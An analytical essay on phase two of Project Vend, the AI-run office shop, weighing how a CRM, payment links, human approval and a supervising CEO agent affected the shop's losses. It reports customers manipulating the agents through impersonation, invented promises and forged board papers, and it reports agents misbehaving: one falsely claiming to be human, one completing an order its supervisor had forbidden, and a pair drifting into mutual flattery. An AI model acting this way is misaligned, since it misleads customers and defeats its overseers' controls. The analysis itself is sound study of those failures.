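The CRM covers customers, orders, suppliers and deliveries. Anthropic does not say what an entry contains or whether Claudius must check it before replying to a customer.

Suppose a customer insists that Claudius promised last week to sell a $40 keyboard for $25. In phase one, Claudius might have had no record of what it had said. With a CRM, it can look up the order and find that it quoted $40. Such a record would have been useful against the employee who, according to Logan Graham, got $200 out of Claudius by inventing a promised discount.

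The check works only if the CRM includes quotes as well as completed sales. If it lists only sales, a missing entry is weak evidence that Claudius never made the promise, because Claudius may have made it on Slack without recording it.

Order records can't confirm or refute a customer's claims about their circumstances. Petersson recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that one person got a free bag of chips by saying he was very poor and had lost his food stamps. The records also can't show whether someone is a manager, or is the person they claim to be. The CRM might even help an impostor, since Claudius could find a long history of paid orders under the name the impostor is using.

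By August 2025 Andon Labs had also given its agents a memory of each person they chatted with, for a different reason. Petersson said that conversations with the agents had become a source of office jokes, and that an agent had to remember people to be fun to talk to. Such memory could help an agent spot inconsistencies in a customer's story, but it could also make the agent more lenient with customers who had been friendly to it.

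An agent can also neglect a record that it has. Andon Labs says its agents made some false statements about special orders because they forgot to check the facts with a tool. Luna, the agent that runs the company's San Francisco store, had dedicated software for scheduling staff, but according to Backlund on Latent Space, it lost track of the software and began keeping schedules in its own text files. It then told people that the store closed at weekends to give the team a break, although it had scheduled employees for those days. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna also forgot its own policy on lateness until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules.

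Anthropic's chart of the shop's profits marks when the CRM was introduced, but Anthropic gives no separate figure for the CRM's effect. The chart combines all the locations and also marks when a second machine opened in San Francisco and when shops opened in New York and London, so a rise in profit after the CRM label could come from any of several changes. Anthropic has not published how often Claudius used the CRM to reject a false claim, which would measure its effect more directly.

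### Collecting the money before ordering

One new tool let Claudius create payment links, which open a checkout page. Anthropic says its purpose was to let Claudius collect payment before ordering an item, which reduced the risk that customers would cheat it. Anthropic lists the tool among several minor improvements, along with tools for making feedback forms and setting reminders.

The risk is greatest with special orders, because few other people may want the item. Suppose an unusual item costs the shop $200, and that the shop could resell it for only $120 if the original customer never paid:

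| Price quoted | Customer pays | Customer never pays |
|---|---|---|
| $260 | $60 profit | $80 loss |
| $150 | $50 loss | $80 loss |

If Claudius waits for payment before ordering, it avoids both $80 losses. It still loses $50 when it quotes $150, because that price is below cost. Payment in advance would therefore not have prevented the losses on tungsten cubes that the shop sold for less than it had paid.

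The links should also help with a simpler problem from phase one, when Claudius sent customers to a Venmo account that did not exist. A software-generated link leads to a real account, as long as Claudius uses the tool instead of making up an address.

An offer of early payment can also lead an agent into a bad deal. In the happy-hour case, Ben presented his purchase of store credit as up-front capital for the business, then paid with the credit itself. To prevent that, the ordering software would have to count only money the shop had received. Andon Labs could check this because card payments appeared in a balance it kept for each agent in its own database.

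Payment in advance also fails to protect the shop if Claudius grants a refund after the shop has bought an unusual item, because the shop is then in the same position as if the customer had never paid. A payment link doesn't stop people from taking goods off the shelf, either. The Wall Street Journal reported that the machine in its office had no door locks or sensors and relied on the honor system and a makeshift security camera.

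### Separate branches for separate conversations

Andon Labs split Claudius into parallel branches because a single agent could not keep up with all its Slack conversations. Backlund told Latent Space that the agent might have ten threads open at once, with new messages arriving unpredictably in each, and that the service became very bad.

Each branch works mainly from the text of its own thread. The branches share some memory, so customers still feel they are dealing with one Claudius.

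The change should make it harder for a mistaken idea to spread from one conversation to another, as happened in phase one. Claudius responded with annoyance to Backlund's curt messages and, while arguing with him, began to claim that it was human. Petersson recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that the claim then spread to its conversations with customers, and that Claudius promised to meet one of them at the vending machine. The episode lasted more than 36 hours. The shop lost no stock as a result, but a false claim about a sale or a discount code could have spread the same way.

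A customer who is refused a discount in one thread could also try again in another, where a different branch might have no record of the refusal. The risk depends on what information the branches share, which Andon Labs has not described. The CRM could prevent this if each branch recorded its refusals there and checked for earlier ones.

The branches do little to stop a customer who keeps pressing within a single thread. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to The Wall Street Journal that Claudius may have unraveled in the newsroom because its context window filled up, which made it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals and rules. A branch that handles one conversation should fill up more slowly than one agent handling them all, but a determined customer could still write enough to fill it.

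Vendo, the agent that bought conference supplies, still had trouble with simultaneous requests in June 2026. Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders from a group of about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters, then ordered everything the night before the event, and that the goods barely arrived in time. Lichtenberg does not describe Vendo's design, so the episode may not reflect how well the branches work.

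### The $5 MacBooks

Andon Labs' software for connecting its agents to Slack used to show them only a user's name, so an agent had little or no way of telling apart two people with exactly the same name. Customers discovered this, created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's, and used it to persuade an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each.

The agent placed no order, because Andon Labs still required a person to carry out the final step of any purchase. If each laptop had cost $1,000, the shop would have lost $9,950 on ten sales. Andon Labs describes the incident in its August 2025 safety report but doesn't name the office or the model, so the agent may not have been Claudius.

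Impersonating someone from Andon Labs probably helped the customers. The company's staff routinely corrected the agents and reminded them to make a profit, so an agent had good reason to take instructions from someone who appeared to work there. The customers used that trust to get the agent to act against that goal.

Neither new tool would have solved this problem. The CRM might have contained accurate information about the real employee, and a payment link would have collected $5 for each laptop. The agent needed a reliable way to tell accounts apart. Slack gives every account a unique identifier, even when two people choose the same name and photograph. Andon Labs implies that it has changed the software but does not explain how.

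Even a reliable identifier shows only which account sent a message, not whether the account's owner has the authority they claim. For example, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal later used forged board papers under her own name.

### Changing the agreement or limiting its cost

In the MacBook case, the agent had already agreed to the sale when the human approval step stopped it from spending money to keep its promise. This prevented the loss but did not make the agent any harder to fool. A unique identifier might have led it to refuse the sale.

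Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs had also begun experimenting with a second, trusted model that edits an agent's replies before customers receive them and sometimes blocks them. Such a model could stop an agent from offering a $5 laptop. He did not say whether Claudius had one, and Anthropic says it added no sophisticated new guardrails against jailbreaks.

Human approval of purchases does not by itself stop Claudius from making concessions that require no purchase, such as discounting a soda already in the fridge or granting store credit. The $50,000 of credit promised in the happy-hour case was one such concession. A human approver could have refused to buy a Cybertruck for $1, but customers could still have spent the credit on goods from the shelf.

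The approver also has to know what the customer is paying. A request to buy a laptop for $1,000 looks like an ordinary special order to an approver who hasn't seen the $5 selling price. In August 2025 Andon Labs' staff were reading nearly all the customer conversations, so they were likely to notice. At a larger company, the approval request would need to show both the cost and the selling price.

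Andon Labs' staff also reviewed outgoing email. Backlund said email was the first place he would add human review, because the agents used it to order from suppliers. In one case, a customer pretended to have a $1 million budget for new language-processing algorithms, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking about licensing some, but the reviewer stopped it.

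### How strict the approvers were

Backlund said on The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs' staff were very lenient in approving purchases. They were always involved in big ones, but they let the agent buy what it wanted unless someone had severely jailbroken it. His example of something they would refuse was a 10-inch titanium cube for perhaps $6,000. The leniency suited the experiment, since stricter approval would have made the results depend more on the staff's judgment than on the agent's. Because the staff did not use their approval to make the shop profitable, ordinary bad purchases could go through.

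The newsroom trial had a similar weakness. Joanna Stern, the Wall Street Journal reporter who hosted the machine, had to approve purchases by the first version of Claudius, but it still obtained a PlayStation 5, a live betta fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. Stern does not explain why these purchases went through. A reporter testing a machine for a story has less reason to refuse an absurd order than an owner who has to pay for it.

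The second version started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80 without approval. But Anthropic's December report says that Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so that it would always check with a person before buying. The set-ups evidently differed, though both belonged to phase two.

An $80 per-purchase limit stops an order for a games console, but Claudius could still make twelve $80 purchases and spend $960 of its $1,000 starting balance. The balance would then be the more important limit. Neither limit prevents Claudius from giving away what it has bought.

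An agent that needs human approval may have to wait for an answer, which can cause problems. In one deployment, Andon Labs' staff paid refunds by hand, but they did not respond for a while as customers were asking for their money back. The CEO agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, began describing a "nuclear payment" crisis in capital letters and created many useless notes and tasks. By its own count, it had waited a little over 30 minutes. Andon Labs warns that in extreme cases such escalation stops agents from using their tools efficiently.

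### Approval after 2025

After the MacBook incident, Andon Labs said it would keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until it was certain that the models and its control systems could withstand such attempts. It reasoned that more foresight could have prevented this trick, but that a company would struggle to find every security flaw before deploying an agent.

Andon Labs did not intend human approval of purchases to be permanent. Its founders expect businesses to stop using it once agents work much faster than people, and they started the company to study the safety problems that would follow. In August 2025, Backlund said that the next step would probably be to set a spending limit and see what happened, but that he wanted the models to improve first.

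By June 2026 Claudius and the CEO agent could buy from Amazon through computer use, operating the website by clicking and typing as a person would. On Latent Space, Backlund described a recent purchase that the CEO agent had told Claudius not to make. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not see the message in time, so it completed the order and cheerfully reported doing so. The CEO agent complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its instructions.

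Backlund did not mention a person approving that purchase. Someone may still have approved it, or Claudius may have been free to place small orders, as it was in the newsroom.

By then, other Andon Labs agents had considerable freedom to spend. Luna received $100,000 and a corporate card to open its store, according to The Next Web. Bengt, an agent in the company's own office, had no spending limit, though Petersson said the staff monitored it closely. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson also told Kristin Stoller, *Fortune*'s editorial director, that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. At Luna's store, however, people reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker before carrying it out. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published a current spending limit for Claudius or said which of its purchases still need a person's approval.

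## The supervising CEO agent

Human approval of purchases did not limit discounts, refunds or store credit. Anthropic and Andon Labs tried to control these with a second AI agent, Seymour Cash. As "CEO" of the shop, Seymour set Claudius's targets and had to approve all its financial decisions.

### Why the operators gave Claudius a boss

Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius gave too little priority to the shop's finances. He and Backlund wanted another agent to supervise Claudius, and they wrote that agent a prompt that pushed it as hard as they could towards profit. Backlund had described such a prompt to The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025. That prompt told a CEO agent to build a vending empire and to be an "evil, super efficient CEO".

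Anthropic says it wanted the CEO agent to put more pressure on Claudius to perform and to stop it from giving so many discounts and free items. Logan Graham presented the CEO to CBS News as the answer to scams by staff. In an Anthropic video, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, the company describes a division of labor in which Claudius talks to employees and Seymour, the CEO, looks after the long-term health of the business.

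To spot a scam, a supervisor needs the facts of the customer's case, such as a record of the price Claudius quoted, but it can apply pressure with only a target. The features Anthropic describes are better suited to applying pressure.

Anthropic had already told Claudius to generate profits in phase one. Unlike Claudius, Seymour would not spend all day answering customers, though it did write to some of them. In the onion case, it replied directly to the employee who had proposed the contract and began by praising the idea.

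### Targets and rules

Seymour had a tool for setting objectives. Anthropic's examples are selling 100 items in a week and making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel reserved for the agents, where they also discussed strategy.

In one message published by Anthropic, Seymour congratulates Claudius on revenue of $408.75, or 208% of the target, and then lists two rules: the CEO must approve all financial decisions, and no price may fall below a 50% margin. Seymour also tells Claudius to monitor tungsten quotes for "urgent service recovery". In retail, service recovery means making amends to a dissatisfied customer, often with a refund or credit.

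In the message, Seymour set a revenue target of $15,000 for the third quarter. He reported revenue so far of $2,649.20, or 17.7% of the target, and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap was actually $12,350.80, so he was off by $63.55. His figure would be right for revenue of $2,712.75, so he may have mixed figures from different times. The mistake was harmless in a progress report, but an error of that size in the cost of one special order could wipe out the profit.

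A revenue target can also work against the margin rule. If Claudius sells an item for $60 that cost the shop $100, it loses $40 but gets $60 closer to the target. An order to sell 100 items has the same weakness. The aim of making no sales at a loss avoids this problem, but it would still allow a discount that removed nearly all the profit.

The margin rule was stricter, but it covered only prices. If the shop bought a lamp for $72, sold it for $144 and later refunded the customer in full, the sale would comply with the rule, but the shop would keep none of the money. Refunds and store credit therefore depended on Seymour's judgment.

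Seymour did not always apply the margin rule to its own ideas. It proposed a price of $0.65 a pound for the onions, which only matched its estimate of their cost. A 50% margin would have required $1.30. It also offered to pay the customer the difference if the market price rose.

Anthropic does not describe any software that blocked a discount or refund until Seymour approved it, so the approval rule may have depended on Claudius choosing to ask. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius began negotiating an hourly wage with that person for security work without first asking Seymour. It mentioned CEO approval only after someone else pointed out that it had no authority to hire.

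There is less evidence that agents ignored a CEO's decisions once they received them. In August 2025, Andon Labs reported on a deployment at an unnamed office, with a CEO and two agents running daily operations. The agents had worked together for months, and Andon Labs had not seen either operations agent try to overrule or bypass the CEO. If Claudius was equally obedient, the shop's losses depended mainly on what Seymour approved.

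### The approval record

According to Anthropic, Seymour denied over one hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient financial treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. This implies more than 800 approvals and an approval rate of about 89%.

Some of those requests probably deserved approval. A customer whose order never arrives, for example, should get a refund. Anthropic does not separate such cases from favors, so we can't tell from the approval rate alone how often Seymour was too generous.

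The rate also leaves out any requests that Claudius never made because it expected Seymour to refuse. The following invented cases both fit a record of 100 denials and 800 approvals:

| | Claudius passes on every request | Claudius refuses some itself |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from customers | 900 | 2,000 |
| Requests passed to the CEO | 900 | 900 |
| Requests the CEO approves | 800 | 800 |
| Share of customers' requests granted | 89% | 40% |

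In the second case, the prospect of asking the CEO has made Claudius much firmer, even though the CEO approves almost every request. The opposite error is possible too, because the record would also omit any concessions Claudius made without asking.

A count of requests also doesn't show how much money was involved. Refusing one request for a free $900 games console would save more than the shop would lose by taking $1 off 800 sodas. If Seymour refused a request and then approved it when Claudius tried again, the record might contain one denial and one approval, even though the customer got everything they wanted.

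### How Claudius changed the CEO's mind

Backlund told Latent Space how the agents came to agree. At first Seymour was tough and kept track of the margins. Claudius would then say that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour would agree to make an exception. As they went back and forth, their views grew closer until they were more or less the same.

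Part of the problem may be that Claudius was arguing customers' cases to Seymour. Seymour was supposed to be skeptical of customers, but these requests came from a colleague. If Claudius had already believed a customer's false story, Seymour would receive it as fact unless it checked the records itself.

The private channel also exposed Seymour to the kind of long conversation that had made Claudius easy to fool. Claudius could keep pleading with Seymour on a customer's behalf without the customer doing anything more.

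Graham told CBS News that the two agents negotiated until they settled on a price to offer the employee. Negotiation is a poor way to enforce a minimum price, because any compromise between the minimum and a lower offer is below the minimum. Suppose an item costs the shop $20, so a 50% margin requires a price of $40, and the customer offers $24. If Claudius argues for $24, Seymour argues for $40 and they settle halfway at $32, the margin is 37.5%.

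The CEO agent, Seymour, had some early success in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. In the newspaper's account, republished by To Vima, Seymour announced in the agents' private chat that it had stopped a promotion in which everything was free. For a while, Claudius refused to lower prices or take special requests. The newer version of the shop also used a better model, so the CEO may not have been the only cause. Seymour later accepted a forged board vote against it after discussing the matter with Claudius.

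### Overnight messages about transcendence

Anthropic says its staff sometimes woke to find that Seymour and Claudius had chatted all night and drifted from business into discussing "eternal transcendence". In the exchange Anthropic published, Seymour celebrates the business going from $0 to $527 "+infinite pipeline across 4 continents" in 12 hours and 47 minutes. (Anthropic's report lists machines in only three cities.) Claudius calls this the absolute pinnacle of achievement and says it has documented the journey in 27 notes.

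Petersson told Latent Space that as the night went on, the messages became more existential and religious and used more capital letters. Andon Labs once converted the agents' messages into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. One group stood out, and a language model labeled it with terms such as "religious", "existential" and "transcendence". Backlund complained that the agents were using up tokens, the units of text that models process, to send each other endless emojis.

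Each agent praised the other's last message in grander terms, and neither questioned the infinite pipeline in the printed exchange. The talk of transcendence did not itself give anything away, but a CEO that responds to business proposals in this way is not checking them.

Andon Labs gives a milder example from its unnamed deployment with a CEO. A customer suggested stocking gym membership cards. An operations agent told the CEO that this could bring in more than $500 a month with no risk, and promised a proposal within two hours. The CEO repeated both claims as fact before seeing any research, and announced an "empire transformation".

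Some of the CEO's grand language may have come from its prompt. Andon Labs listed the CEO's use of words such as "empire" among its concerns about power-seeking, though it saw no agent act on such words. If this CEO had the prompt that Backlund described, the company had told it to build an empire. The prompt seems to have affected how the CEO talked more than how firmly it refused requests.

### Why the agents converged

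Anthropic points out that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, which would explain why they shared many deficiencies and blind spots. A speaker in the video transcribed by Learning Library likewise suggests that having Claude as both CEO and store manager was "just too similar". Neither agent noticed the legal problem with the onion contract, which supports this explanation.

But using the same model does not explain everything. Seymour started out strict and softened during its discussions with Claudius, even though both used the same model throughout. Copies of a model can also reach different conclusions when they receive different information. The happy-hour agent recognized its losses once someone asked about the finances, so a second copy given only the accounts to review might have objected much sooner.

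Petersson's explanation, which he told Latent Space was only a hypothesis, is that training leaves the models helpful assistants "deep down", however strongly a prompt tells them to pursue profit. Andon Labs found sycophancy in all its agents, not only those running Claude, so a CEO agent running another developer's model might also have given way.

A CEO running on xAI's Grok might also have resisted manipulation for longer. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Grok was harder to jailbreak than Claude, though this was his impression and he had no figures. Running the CEO on Grok while keeping Claudius on Claude would test this, but neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published such a test.

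Petersson's hypothesis also involves the context window, which after a few hours of conversation contains mostly the agents' own messages. He suspects that this makes them revert to their underlying character as assistants. That would explain why the CEO's strictness faded, and it fits Andon Labs' finding that the agents wrote less professionally to each other than to customers. Andon Labs also noticed that models' language seemed to become more exaggerated as they interacted with themselves and with other models.

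Anthropic compares the overnight messages to the "spiritual bliss attractor state", which it had seen in its own earlier tests and described in the Claude 4 system card, a report on those models' behavior and safety. A host of Latent Space recalled that in those tests, two copies of Claude left to talk at length began writing in emojis and remarking that silence was golden.

This kind of escalation can happen without a second agent. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Claude Haiku, running the simulated business in Vending-Bench, had threatened a simulated supplier with an "ultimate thermonuclear small claims court filing". Haiku had no fellow agent to encourage it.

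Using the same model for both agents, its training and a crowded context could all have contributed, but they call for different remedies. A CEO model from another developer would help most with shared blind spots. If long conversations are the main problem, an operator could keep the same model and give the CEO a fresh context for each request, containing the cost, the proposed price and the customer's order history. The CEO would then make one decision without further discussion. This is worth trying first because Seymour began strict and because it is the easier change.

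### Clothius and the benefit of a separate job

Anthropic and Andon Labs added a third agent, Clothius, to handle custom merchandise. Petersson told Latent Space that custom merchandise orders were one of the most common requests at the time. Clothius had its own tools for placing images on products and ordering them. It mostly made clothing such as T-shirts and hats, but its most popular product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball.

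Anthropic considered Clothius more successful than Seymour, and thinks this was partly because Clothius's role was clearly separate from Claudius's. Clothius took over the merchandise, leaving Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Seymour reviewed decisions that Claudius was already making, so an order could take twice as much discussion without getting a better price.

Clothius also had an easier job in some ways. Employees wanted goods with their company's logo, which they could not buy more cheaply in a nearby shop. The laser etching machine helped with the tungsten cubes. Even with Clothius in a separate role, the shop sold its own branded hats at a loss. Still, the comparison suggests that adding an agent can help when it takes over a distinct part of the work, even if it has the same general weaknesses as the others.

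### Whether the shop made money in spite of its CEO

Anthropic concluded that the CEO, Seymour, was not much help and may even have been a hindrance, and that the business may have started to make money in spite of it. Anthropic's main reason is that although discounts and free items fell after Seymour arrived, refunds and store credits rose.

The timing suggests that adding a CEO was not enough to make the shop profitable. Seymour was working by September 2025 at the latest, since it sent a message about the third quarter, and the low total so far in that message suggests it was sent earlier in the quarter. Andon Labs wrote on 28 August that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit. The Decoder, describing Anthropic's chart, reports consistent weekly profits only from October. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so the newer model may have helped, although the company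 does not say when Claudius began using it.

Seymour's refusals count in its favor. Claudius was so generous in phase one that, working alone, it would probably have granted many of those requests. The CEO may also have kept it from proposing others. Anthropic is somewhat more positive about the new arrangement in the video, transcribed by Learning Library. It says the business stabilized after the new agents arrived and the underlying architecture changed, and that these changes seem to have reduced some of the losses.

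The CEO was a hindrance only if the concessions it encouraged cost more than the ones it prevented. A boss's approval could have made Claudius more comfortable granting a doubtful refund, and discussing how to satisfy a customer could have led it to offer credit it would not have thought of alone. But Anthropic has not published the value of the requests Seymour approved and refused, or results from a comparable period without a CEO. The evidence that Seymour was a weak supervisor is therefore stronger than the evidence that the shop would have earned more without it.

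### Stricter prompts and a new division of work

Anthropic says more aggressive prompting eventually solved some of Seymour's problems, including the nightly conversations about spiritual matters, but it does not say whether Seymour's approval rate also fell. An instruction to stop rambling is easier to follow than one to refuse undeserved requests, because refusing them requires the agent to judge which customers have a good case.

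By June 2026, when both agents ran on a newer Sonnet model, their jobs had become more distinct. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour was handling new projects, such as a mystery box it wanted to sell, while Claudius dealt with daily requests. He thought they had divided the work quite nicely.

This arrangement is closer to the one that had worked with Clothius. Because Seymour was spending more of its time on other things, the later improvement in Claudius's quotes is little evidence of whether an AI supervisor can control a generous shopkeeper. Backlund said that Andon Labs had not explored enough ways of combining agents, and that its view of the CEO arrangement was mainly an intuition based on earlier models.

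The new division did not prevent every conflict. Claudius completed a purchase against Seymour's orders, which it read too late, and Seymour told it that they would have to talk about its job. Software that let only one of them place the order could have prevented the mistake, but a stricter boss could not have prevented it by sending another message that Claudius read too late.

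## Did the shop give less away? Reading the published figures

Anthropic has published only four before-and-after figures for the concessions customers obtained, and it links all four to the arrival of Seymour Cash, the CEO agent. It reports that the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Anthropic does not give the starting numbers, the dollar values or the dates of the two periods. Some press coverage made the result look better than it was. The Decoder, for example, reported that discounts and free items fell but left out the rise in refunds and credits.

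### Why the total is unknown

Let D, F, R and C stand for the numbers of discounts, free items, refunds and store credits before the CEO arrived. The number of concessions afterwards was:

0.2D + 0.5F + 3R + 2C

This is smaller than the earlier total, D + F + R + C, only if 0.8D + 0.5F is greater than 2R + C. For the total to have fallen, the shop must have started with many more discounts and free items than refunds and credits. It may well have, because Anthropic describes numerous discount codes and some free items in phase one and does not mention refunds. But the period before the CEO probably included some weeks after phase one, and nobody has published its counts. Seymour approved more than 800 requests for lenient treatment, but even if each approval led to exactly one concession, we could not work out the four separate counts from the number of approvals.

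The number of concessions is also a poor guide to their value. Suppose that every item sells for $10 and every discount is 25%, so that a discount is worth $2.50 and a free item, refund or credit is worth $10. The two invented shops below both match Anthropic's four figures:

| Concession | Shop A before | Shop A after | Shop B before | Shop B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 100 ($250) | 20 ($50) | 100 ($250) | 20 ($50) |
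| Free items | 20 ($200) | 10 ($100) | 20 ($200) | 10 ($100) |
| Refunds | 10 ($100) | 30 ($300) | 2 ($20) | 6 ($60) |
| Store credits | 10 ($100) | 20 ($200) | 2 ($20) | 4 ($40) |
| Total | 140 ($650) | 80 ($650) | 124 ($490) | 40 ($250) |

Shops A and B differ only in how many refunds and credits they granted at the start. Shop A makes 43% fewer concessions but gives away the same amount as before, while Shop B cuts its giveaways by almost half.

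Shop B's improvement also depends on the refunds being small. If they averaged $100, the shop would have given away $670 before and $790 after. The average could be that high if customers mostly wanted their money back on special orders, which tend to cost more than snacks and have more chances to go wrong.

The figures also depend on how much the shop sold, because Anthropic reports total concessions rather than concessions per sale. If sales doubled between the two periods, a tripling of refunds would mean only 50% more refunds per sale, and discounts per sale would have fallen by 90%. The shop expanded during 2025, but Anthropic does not say which locations the four figures cover.

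### Refunds and credits that the shop owed

The count probably includes some refunds that the shop owed because an order never arrived. Payment links, one of the other changes, may have made these refunds more common by letting Claudius collect the money before ordering the goods. If a supplier then failed to deliver, the shop had to return the payment. Under the older practice, a customer who had not yet paid would not have needed a refund. Refunds could therefore have risen without Claudius becoming more generous.

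Store credit is ambiguous in a different way, because a customer can lose out by accepting it in place of a card refund. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a customer service agent with private instructions to give store credit instead of card refunds. The agent succeeded only if the customer never realized that a card refund was available. There is no evidence that Seymour or Claudius treated anyone this way, but a count of credits would include any such cases along with the gifts.

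Anthropic takes a less charitable view of the increase. It says that Seymour granted refunds and credits "in the place of discounts", and that both meant giving up the revenue entirely. Its staff could read the conversations, so they could judge better than outsiders whether customers deserved the money. But Anthropic has not published a breakdown, so readers cannot tell what share of the refunds the shop owed.

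### The profit record

The evidence on profit is more encouraging. Anthropic says weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as phase two went on. The Decoder describes Anthropic's chart as running from March to December 2025, with sharp losses in April and May and steady profits from October. Phase one ended on 17 April, so the May losses came after the month Anthropic covered in its first report.

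Anthropic is more cautious elsewhere in the same December report, joking that international expansion might be premature for a business that cannot yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The two statements are compatible, because a shop can have a profitable week while losing money on some items.

By June 2026 Petersson was much more confident. He told Lichtenberg that the machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it had started to become "a bit boring", and that after a year he did not think humans could do much better. He gave no figures, and his company promotes the idea of AI-run businesses.

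Even a reliable profit would not prove that the shop had stopped giving things away. Suppose it gives away $650 in each of two months. In the first, it earns $500 before counting the giveaways, so it loses $150. In the second, a popular line of merchandise adds $400 to its earnings, so it makes $250 while giving away just as much.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) found a similar gap between profit and caution in a simulation where AI agents run online stores for a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, even though it ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers, because it made enough money elsewhere to absorb the losses.

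Conversely, a shop that cuts its discounts by 80% could lose the benefit by ordering goods that nobody buys. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents manage 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days and found that better results on individual measures did not consistently lead to stronger growth, because inventory and operating costs reduced the gains.

There are also gaps in what the profit chart covers:

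- It combines all locations, so a profitable office could hide losses at another.
- Anthropic does not say how it accounts for store credit. If it counts only money received, credit granted in December would reduce the shop's takings in some later week, after the chart ends.
- Anthropic does not say whether the profit is what remains after paying Andon Labs for its labor. It also does not mention the cost of running the models. Shi and colleagues found that models ranked differently once they compared returns with the cost of running each model.

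### The 17.7% figure

In the phase two message about the third quarter, Seymour reported that revenue had reached 17.7% of its $15,000 target. The blog CalcSnippets gives this figure more significance than it deserves by listing it among the numbers that improved in phase two, alongside the falls in discounts and free items.

The figure dates from before the quarter ended. At an even pace, the shop would have reached 17.7% of its $15,000 target about 16 days into the 92-day quarter, in mid-July. The same percentage at the end of September would have left it far short of the target. Anthropic published the message without a date and has not published the quarter's final revenue.

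Seymour also chose the target, and it was ambitious. Andon Labs reported that all seven of its machines together had sold a little over $14,000 of goods by 28 August. Missing the target would therefore be weak evidence of how well the shop was doing.

### What else changed

Anthropic describes Project Vend as a free-form experiment. That was a reasonable way to find out what could go wrong in an AI-run shop, but it makes attribution very hard. We can't easily tell which change caused each improvement, including the four changes in concessions that followed the CEO's arrival.

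The models may have affected the kind of concessions the shop made as well as the number. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests how AI agents handle retail requests that the shop's policy does not clearly settle. Agents told to be very helpful denied the fewest requests, whichever model they used. But the models differed in whether they instead gave a full refund, gave a partial refund or passed the case to someone else. So moving Claudius and Seymour from Sonnet 4.0 to 4.5 could have changed the balance between discounts and refunds even without the new hierarchy.

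Claudius also received new instructions, research tools, a CRM system and separate branches for separate conversations. These changes should have reduced losses from muddled orders and careless quotes even without a CEO.

Some of the profit came from Clothius's branded merchandise, the in-house engraving of tungsten cubes and the additional machines. The shop could have earned that money without Claudius getting any better at refusing discounts.

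Anthropic says Claudius, Clothius and Seymour also still needed a lot of human support in phase two, to stock the shelves and to get them out of difficult situations with customers. If a staff member cancels a foolish deal, the shop's accounts look the same as if Claudius had refused it.

### Customers who stopped asking

The customers may have changed as much as the shop. Anthropic says it helped that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Anthropic later noticed that attempts to trick Claudius had slowed in general. Employees had been testing it for many months, and an AI-run shop in the office had come to seem normal.

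This alone could produce a large fall in discounts. Suppose customers ask for 1,000 discounts in one period and Claudius grants half of them, or 500. If they ask for only 200 in the next period and it still grants half, the number falls to 100. That is an 80% reduction, the same as Anthropic reports, even though Claudius grants the same share of requests as before.

Fatigue could help explain the rise in refunds and credits. Customers who were bored with asking for discount codes, or who had learned that Claudius now refused to give them, might have complained about their orders instead. Anthropic does not report whether this happened, and most of the tricks it describes from this period are different.

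There are reasons not to give fatigue too much weight. The new machines in New York and London introduced Claudius to employees who had not spent months playing with it, which should have brought new requests. The profits from October onwards also depended on honest sales, not just the absence of dishonest ones. But the newsroom trial suggests new customers made a difference. The shop there lost more than $1,000 in three weeks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*, though the reporters used an older version for part of that time.

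Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing the share of requests that Claudius granted. Andon Labs' estimate of several attempted tricks a day at each deployment suggests that someone kept at least a rough count.

### The evidence for each change

The table lists the main steps meant to limit losses and the evidence for each. Where it gives no measurement, Anthropic and Andon Labs have not published one that isolates that step's effect.

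| Change | Loss it targeted | Published measurement | Operators' judgment | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models | Bad pricing and excessive generosity | None | A major change, but Claudius remained eager to please | New prompts and tools |
| Stricter prompts | Unwise discounts | None | Helped | Customers asked for fewer deals |
| Research before quoting | Quotes below cost | None | Among the most effective changes | Newer models |
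| Purchase costs on display | Stock sold below cost | None | A simple change to make such sales less likely | Research before quoting |
| CRM | False claims about earlier dealings | A label on the profit chart | A useful tool | New locations |
| Payment links | Customers who never pay | None | Reduced the risk of cheating | Customers may rarely have failed to pay |
| Separate branches | Muddled orders | None | Needed because service had become very bad | Newer models cope better with long histories |
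| Human approval of purchases | Ruinous orders | None | Necessary for high-stakes actions | Staff also corrected the agents in conversation |
| CEO agent | Discounts and free items | Discounts down about 80%, free items halved, refunds tripled, credits doubled | Not much help, perhaps a hindrance | Customer fatigue and all the other changes |
| Clothius and the etching machine | Unprofitable merchandise | Profit margins on individual products | More successful than the CEO | Strong demand for branded goods |

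The CEO is the only measure with published figures for concessions, and Anthropic rates it lowest. There are no figures at all for the measures Anthropic rates highest, so outsiders can't check its assessment, though its staff watched the shop for months and may well be right about what worked.

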